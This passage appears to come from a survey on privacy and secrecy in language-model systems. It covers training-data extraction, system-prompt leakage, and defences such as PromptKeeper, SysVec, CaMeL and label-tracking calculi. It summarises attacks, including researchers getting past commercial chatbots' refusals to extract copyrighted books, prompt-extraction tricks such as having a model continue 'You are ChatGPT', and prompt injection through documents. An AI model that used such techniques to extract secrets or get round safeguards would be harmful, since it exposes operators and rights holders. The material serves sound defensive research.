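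Membership inference means guessing whether a record was in a model's training data. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) connects it to counterfactual memorization, in which a model predicts a record better than it would have without training on it. An observer can use this gap to guess whether the record was in the training data.

A privacy audit turns the success of such guesses into a number. Let A be the set of models for which the observer says "this record was included". Under differential privacy,

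rate of correct detections ≤ e^ε × rate of false alarms + δ

Suppose the observer flags 50 percent of the included canaries and 1 percent of the excluded ones. If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. After allowing for sampling error, that result would refute a developer's claim that ε is 2, and it might help the developer find a mistake in the clipping code. If the observer flagged only 5 percent of the included canaries, the audit would show that ε is at least 1.6, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

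An audit can only give a lower bound on the leak, because the definition covers every possible set A and the audit tries one. A better attack might flag 90 percent of the canaries. The model may also have memorized real letters more strongly than random numbers, or reveal them only in reply to questions the auditor didn't think of. Nobody has proved an upper bound on the leak for a model trained without noise.

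### When a matching passage is evidence

Outside researchers usually can't plant canaries or retrain the model. Instead, they give it the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. It could also do this because the text is predictable, so they need a substitute for a copy of the model trained without the passage.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use similar text that the model can't have seen as a comparison. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 passages from articles that appeared after the data was collected. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked its continuation. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, but the comparison passages gave a false-alarm rate of 1.84 percent. With 50-token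 continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

Their test also gives each passage a score, such as the probability of an exact continuation, and compares it with the scores of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means hardly any unseen text scores as well. This is true even if the prompt reveals the answer. When the researchers asked a chat version of OLMo to repeat passages pasted into the prompt, it repeated passages from its training data and unseen ones equally often, so the test gave no evidence of memorization.

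Cooper and colleagues use the same idea to respond to the earlier finding that models sometimes complete passages removed from their training data. They argue that near-duplicates of those passages probably remained, and that a properly matched comparison would still distinguish memorized text from predictable text. They also stress that a passage that fails the test may still be memorized, since another prompt might get the model to produce it.

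The test is weaker than retraining because it assumes that the old and new passages are equally predictable apart from the effect of training. A 2024 article may cover subjects that are harder for the model to predict.

### Books recovered from open models

Copyright lawsuits have made books the best-studied case. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This requires access to the model's probabilities but no repeated sampling.

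A high probability of reproducing a passage is unlikely to arise by coincidence. A model that gives each correct token a 90 percent chance still produces all 50 tokens only about once in 200 tries. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that the models had at least a 1 percent or at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing. All three models had trained on a collection that contains both books.

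| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, even though it could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the whole collection. The researchers gave it the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book and got it to generate an almost perfect copy of the rest.

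As a check, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. They also tested Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on the older books. The only passages that met their threshold were copyright notices and widely quoted text, such as Bible verses.

In the 2026 work, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set the threshold for each book by comparing it with a newer book by the same author. The highest-scoring original passages in the newer books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so any passage above its book's threshold counted as memorized. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a fourth test book, *Killer Instinct*.

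Much of that text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence, which at 1,000 attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, an observer could expect to get 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. An observer who has the weights can still calculate the probabilities of the other passages directly and learn from them that the book was in the training data.

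### Books recovered from commercial chatbots

Commercial services hide their probabilities and train their models to refuse such requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied a short opening passage from a book, asked for the continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

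Given the plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. Gemini's longest passage was 9,070 words, and the whole run cost $2.44. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past the safeguards, Claude produced 95.8 percent of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0 percent and stopped after the first chapter.

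Most of the other experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. A novel published at the end of July 2025, which none of the models could have seen, produced no match. These models are more than a year old, and the researchers used different settings for different services and kept the best run for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. The results do show that a model can still hold text in its weights when it refuses to reproduce it.

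*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, a figure that includes matches as short as five words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) objects that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches are often coincidences. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction, so the dispute is over how much of each book the models had memorized.

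None of these percentages applies to the complaint letter, because popular books appear in training data many times, in full and in quotations, while the letter may appear once. The results for *Sandman Slim* suggest that models retain little of the text that appears rarely in their training data, but even if the average is low, a model may still reveal a particular customer's address.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

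For copyright, it may be enough that a model is unlikely to copy its training data, even if it doesn't protect every record against every inference. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes a standard called near access-freeness. The standard follows American copyright law, under which a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar.

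For each protected work C, the developer names a safe model that trained without C. In the strictest version, the deployed model is k-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every work C and every set E of possible answers,

Pr[model's answer to x is in E] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe model's answer to x is in E]

Let E be the set of answers that copy a page of C. If the safe model would produce such an answer by chance with probability 10⁻³⁰, then with k = 10 the deployed model would produce one with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷.

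One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible answer, take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the first model has memorized a page and gives it a probability of 0.9, but the second gives it 10⁻³⁰, the combined model uses 10⁻³⁰ before rescaling. Rescaling multiplies each probability by 1/(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions. When d is 0.5, no answer is more than twice as likely as under the model trained without the work, so k = 1. If copies of the work are in both halves, the argument fails because both models were trained on it.

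*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still enable a user to copy a work word for word. The standard limits the answer to each prompt separately, and the limits multiply over a conversation. With k = 1, the combined factor over 100 prompts is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which cancels out the tiny probability in the example above. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, since it limits what the weights depend on.

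Even a single prompt can be enough to make the model reproduce text from a work in its training data. The bound is relative to the safe model's answer to the same prompt, so it gives little protection if the prompt makes the safe model likely to produce the text too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows that this can happen when the user supplies only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

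The standard is also too weak for private records, because it limits only how much more likely an answer becomes. Suppose a model trained without the complaint letter would print the letter's address in reply to some question 1 percent of the time, and the deployed model has a filter that blocks any address from its training letters. Every other answer becomes about 1 percent more likely, so the deployed model passes with k = 0.015. But a customer who notices that it never gives that address can infer that the letter was in the training data. Differential privacy limits decreases in likelihood as well as increases, so the deployed model would fail unless δ were at least 0.01.

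## Can a system be built so that secrecy does not depend on the network?

Private training works for a network of any size because clipping and noise limit each record's effect, regardless of what the network would otherwise have learned from it. A system prompt can get comparable protection if the surrounding software controls which text the network reads. If that software keeps a secret from the copy of the network that writes the public answer, nobody has to prove what the network does with the secret.

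### Secure multi-execution

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) introduced secure multi-execution, which runs two copies of a program, as self-composition does, but to prevent leaks rather than detect them. Both copies receive the same public input, but only the private copy receives the real secret, while the public copy receives a dummy value in its place. The system publishes only the public copy's output, and people allowed to know the secret get their output from the private copy.

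Devriese and Piessens give the example of a webmail page containing malicious code that reads the email a user is writing and adds the text to the address of an image, so that requesting the image sends the email to a stranger's server. Under secure multi-execution, only the public copy of the code can request the image, and that copy receives the value "undefined" instead of the email. The private copy receives the email, but the browser ignores its request for the image.

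If P(x, y) is the public output for public input x and secret y, an observer now sees P(x, d), where d is the dummy. The real secret doesn't appear in that expression, so it can't affect the output. This holds for any program, including one written by an attacker. Devriese and Piessens also proved that the secret can't affect when the output appears or whether the program finishes, as long as the public copy never waits for the private one.

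A program that satisfies noninterference gives the same public output for the dummy as for the real secret, so its users notice no difference as long as it finishes. Secure multi-execution changes the public output only if the program would have leaked. The operator doesn't need to know in advance whether the program leaks.

Running multiple copies of a program takes extra computation. On a standard set of JavaScript tests, running the copies in parallel on a two-core computer took 2 to 25 percent longer and used 50 to 100 percent more memory. Running them one after the other at least doubled the time on most tests. More kinds of secret require more copies. According to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021), the system needs a run for every combination of the labels in the input, so ten independent labels can require 1,024 runs. *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation*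 (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) brought the method closer to self-composition by rewriting the program to get the same effect.

### What the public answer loses

For the shop's chatbot, the public copy would calculate F(W, s₀, q, r), where s₀ is a dummy system prompt. If the shop treats its whole prompt as secret, customers get a generic assistant without the shop's tone or discount rule. The private copy would offer 15 percent off to a customer who threatens to cancel, but only the shop's staff could read the offer. If the staff have no use for the private copy's output, the shop can save money by not running that copy.

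Devriese and Piessens proved their theorems for deterministic programs. They saw no fundamental obstacle to including random choices but left the proof to others. The proof is short for a single chatbot answer. If the server draws r independently of the real prompt, the answer has the same distribution under every real prompt. The server must also keep the two copies from affecting each other through shared batches or caches.

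The shop can recover most of the lost quality through declassification, which Rafnsson and Sabelfeld added to the method in *Secure Multi-Execution*. If only the access key is secret, the public copy can receive the real tone instructions and discount rule along with a dummy key. Customers then get the service the shop intended, and the answers can't depend on the real key. This provides the guarantee that the two-copy proof was meant to provide, without requiring any analysis of the network.

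The chatbot still has to look up orders, but it can do so without reading the key. It can write a request for order 4711, and ordinary software can add the key when sending the request to the database. That software must also check that the customer is allowed to see order 4711 and must keep the key out of the result and any error message.

The discount rule can stay out of the model's context too. A separate program can read the customer's message, calculate the discount due and give the model only the result, such as "offer 15 percent". The rule can then affect the answer only through that result. Someone still has to write a program that recognizes a threat to cancel, and customers can still learn about the rule by trying many messages.

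### Testing an answer before sending it

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) describes a system meant to protect the system prompt without giving up its benefits in every conversation. The system first writes an answer with the real prompt and tests it for leaks. If the test detects a leak, the system discards the answer and writes another with a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only generic instructions.

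The test uses the average log probability that the model, given the real prompt, assigned to the tokens in the answer. Before deployment, the operator measures how this number is distributed for answers written with and without the prompt. PromptKeeper then compares how well a new answer fits each distribution. At the standard setting, the test is designed to miss 5 percent of leaking answers. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting a leaking answer through, a customer who tried 14 times would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

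The true rate for an attacker could be higher or lower, because the operator estimates the distributions from ordinary questions and an attacker chooses unusual ones. The average can also miss small leaks. For example, a truthful "yes" to a question about the key's first character might have an ordinary log probability.

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. They scored how similar an attacker's result was to the real prompt, on a scale up to 100. When the attacker asked Llama for its prompt in 16 ways, the average similarity was 91.0 with no defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. A model with no system prompt scored 73.2, so by this measure the defence removed almost everything the attack could reveal.

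PromptKeeper worked less well when the attacker asked ordinary questions and used another network to reconstruct the prompt from the answers. On Mistral, it lowered the score from 91.5 to 86.8. A model with no prompt scored 83.5, so PromptKeeper closed about 59 percent of the gap. On Llama, it closed about 75 percent.

Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to regenerate an answer when it detects a leak, because a refusal can confirm an attacker's guess. They demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. An attacker told it to say "I draft at most N words" for different values of N. A version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing when it detected a leak gave no answer when N was close to 100, which revealed the limit. The version that regenerates answers repeated the sentence for every N.

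Regeneration can still leak information, because the decision to regenerate depends on the secret. In the word-limit experiment, the real and dummy prompts both led to the same sentence, which hid the switch. But a customer could ask the chatbot to repeat a guess at the secret and then greet them in its usual way. If the shop's prompt calls for an unusual greeting and the reply contains a generic one, the customer can infer that the guess triggered the test. Regeneration may also delay the reply. Jiang and colleagues describe regenerated answers as indistinguishable from normal ones, but support this with experiments rather than a proof.

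TightLip, an older system for Linux, had a similar design. As Devriese and Piessens describe it, TightLip ran a second copy of a program on files with the confidential data removed and compared the two copies' requests to the operating system. When the requests differed, it could replace the original with the second copy. Secure multi-execution needs no such switch because every public output comes from the copy with the dummy.

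Better detection would miss fewer leaks. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) found that a simple classifier could predict leaks from a model's hidden states before the model wrote a word. It scored above 90 percent on a measure where random guessing scores 50 percent. But if a service switched prompts based on the classifier's prediction, its choice of prompt would still depend on the secret.

### Prompts that the model can't recite

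Another defence replaces the text of the prompt with numbers. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Can't Steal Nothing* that developers can't just train a model to stop repeating its context, because it needs that ability to summarize or quote a document. Training it to refuse suspicious requests leaves room for new attacks. In one attack they devised, the attacker guesses how the prompt begins, for example "You are ChatGPT", and asks the model to continue. This worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5.

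SysVec translates the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the network's hidden states. The context then contains no prompt for the model to repeat. Its designers considered changing the weights instead, but this would require a separate set of changes for every application, and OpenAI's users had created more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT within two months. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) recommends the same general approach after finding that Gemma 3 27B often recited a system prompt meant to defend it against attacks.

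Cao and colleagues report that SysVec reduces leakage in tests. It doesn't provide noninterference, because the vector is calculated from the prompt and is supposed to have the same effect on the answers. A customer who threatens to cancel still gets the discount, and an attacker can still infer the chatbot's role, tone and rules from the answers, so SysVec mainly protects the prompt's exact wording.

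The vector is also a poor place for an access key. Putting a key there serves no purpose unless the vector conveys it well enough for the model to use, and in that case a customer may be able to get the model to write it down.

### Labels around an unknown function

Many AI agents combine data from several sources, and their operators need to track where each secret goes. Label tracking does this by attaching a label to every value in a program. If the program adds a secret number to a public one, the tracking software labels the sum secret. The software treats the language model as an unknown function and gives each reply all the labels of the conversation that produced it.

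In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved that programs that call language models can be built so that secrecy does not depend on the network. They designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, first published in February 2026. A program written in it can send messages to a model, run code that the model writes, make a temporary copy of a conversation, and clear a conversation. A shop, for example, could use one conversation to draft a memo about secret supplier prices and another to talk to a customer. The label "secret" would then apply only to the conversation with the prices.

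Their main theorem is a form of probabilistic noninterference. Suppose a program runs from two starting points that differ only in values the observer isn't allowed to see. If the program always finishes, the observer's view has the same probability distribution in both cases. If some runs don't finish, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if those probabilities are 2 and 4 percent, the distance is at most 3 percent.

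The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that skips each calculation as soon as its label becomes secret and substitutes an empty value. This version behaves identically from both starting points because it never uses the values that differ. It also gives every visible result at least as high a probability as the real program does. The two real distributions therefore share an upper limit and can differ only if some runs fail to finish. The imaginary version serves much the same purpose as the public copy in secure multi-execution, but nobody has to run it.

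Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, has verified the theorem. The program that calls the model is also written in Lean, and Garby and colleagues proved that its behavior matches their theory. The theorem assumes nothing about the model's training or intentions, so it holds even if an attacker trained the model to leak.

The theorem does make assumptions about the system around the model. Replies must follow a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation. A server can violate this if it lets one user's request affect another's. The developer must also label every secret correctly and check labels wherever data leaves the system. Because both runs use the same model, the theorem doesn't cover text that the model memorized in training, such as a complaint letter.

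If a label check stops a run, the run counts as one that doesn't finish. A customer who can see that it stopped may learn only one bit, but if the system allows unlimited retries, customers could learn a whole key this way.

### CaMeL and PACE

CaMeL is an earlier system that protects agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent will read. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted documents but can't take actions. Software tracks labels on the data while the program runs and blocks actions that break the operator's rules.

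Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL labels the variable secret only if the change is made, so the variable stays public and the program sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. The LLMbda calculus stops programs that try to change public data in a branch that depends on a secret.

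They also compared the two systems on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, an agent written in the LLMbda calculus completed 75 percent of tasks when nobody was attacking it. CaMeL completed 67 percent with its rules off and 38 percent with them on. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks replaced a file of payment instructions that the user had asked the agent to follow. These tests measure whether outsiders can control an agent, not whether its answers reveal a secret.

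In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues extended CaMeL to teams of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They found that a team can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each member, because one agent may pass untrusted text to another as a trusted instruction. Their version, which sends instructions and data separately, reduced the average success rate of attacks on five models to zero, from 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL and 12.9 percent with no protection.

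They acknowledge that their system can violate the property that Garby and colleagues proved. Untrusted data can't add steps to an agent's program, but it can determine which existing branch runs, and so change what the agent does. Their example concerns untrusted inputs, but a branch that depends on secret data could reveal that data. If an agent sends one message when a balance is high and another when it is low, the recipient learns something about the balance, even though the program ran as planned. The new version also inherits the gap in CaMeL's label tracking.

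In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that checks each action immediately before an agent takes it. The system traces where the data came from, looks for paths that could carry a secret out, and checks that the user's request authorizes the action. They call probabilistic noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

A check before deployment may not be enough. Suppose an add-on for sending email comes with written instructions for the model. A harmless version has instructions to use a fixed template, while a malicious version has instructions to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the versions apart. For the same reason, self-composition of the add-on's code is not enough, and the analyst also needs an adequate description of how the model chooses the message.

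PACE detects secrets that an agent has copied or encoded in certain standard ways, but it can miss secrets that have been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. Its formal guarantees apply to a stricter configuration than the one tested, which can allow some actions that the path check would block. In the tests, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14.

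### Withhold or declassify

Label tracking is not a practical way to protect an access key that is in a chatbot's context. Like a simple type system, it would label every reply secret, so the chatbot couldn't even tell customers the shop's opening hours. To send a reply, the shop would have to remove the key from the context or declassify the reply.

Declassifying a reply means accepting whatever it reveals. FIDES, another label-tracking system for agents, can optionally release values that have only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, because each can reveal very little. Garby and colleagues point out that a single run cannot show whether such a value is a harmless release or a real leak. Small releases also add up when a customer can ask many questions.

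A more powerful network wouldn't remove this choice, because a secret can improve a public answer only by changing it.

### Combining models trained on separate data

Private prediction applies the idea of an unknown function to training data. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a model on each one. The models vote on every token of an answer. The system adds random noise to the vote counts and outputs the token with the highest total. The user never sees the individual models or their votes.

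Suppose there are 1,000 models and only one shard contains the complaint letter. Removing the letter can change only one model's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. If the system adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to every count, each of these two changes can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/20). Together, they can change the probability of any next token by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. This is differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and it holds whatever the individual models have memorized.

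With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest noise value is typically about 225. If 900 models vote for the same token, it therefore almost always wins, and a single vote for the customer's street name makes almost no difference. But if the models disagree and no token gets more than about 225 votes, a random token may win because of the noise. The developer can reduce this problem by having a model trained only on public data suggest a short list of candidates.

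The privacy loss grows with every token. Simply adding the losses gives a 100-token answer an ε of 10, which allows the letter to change the answer's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. More careful accounting can give a smaller total, but the provider still has to limit the number of answers, a limit that private training doesn't require. If ten shards contain copies of the letter, those copies can change ten votes, so the bound for each token rises from e^0.1 to e.

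Running 1,000 models for every token also takes a lot of compute, and each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. The developer can start with one public model and fine-tune a copy on each shard, but this protects only the fine-tuning data. Private prediction doesn't protect a system prompt, because every model would need to read the same prompt.

### Should operators treat prompts as secrets?

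OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to consider a system prompt secret or use it as a security control. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who discovers the limit may find a way around it if only the prompt enforces it, but knowing the limit doesn't help the customer exceed it if the bank's ordinary software enforces it.

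*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes earlier research that also warned companies against treating prompts as a "secret sauce", since simple requests could expose them. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications* summarizes a June 2026 study in which more than 80 percent of 1,200 applications leaked. Many of their prompts included instructions not to disclose them, but this gave limited protection.

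Operators have a commercial reason to keep trying to protect their prompts. Jiang and colleagues argue that a prompt can be a greater competitive advantage than the model, because rivals can often use the same model. Cao and colleagues call prompts the most valuable asset in many applications. A competitor could copy in seconds a prompt that a company may have spent months refining.

OWASP's case is strongest for passwords, access rights and spending limits, because one leak can do serious damage and ordinary software can handle them better. It is weaker for the wording of a prompt, where a defence that makes copying slower or less accurate can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. But the operator should expect rivals to learn the rules that customers can observe, since OWASP notes that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application.
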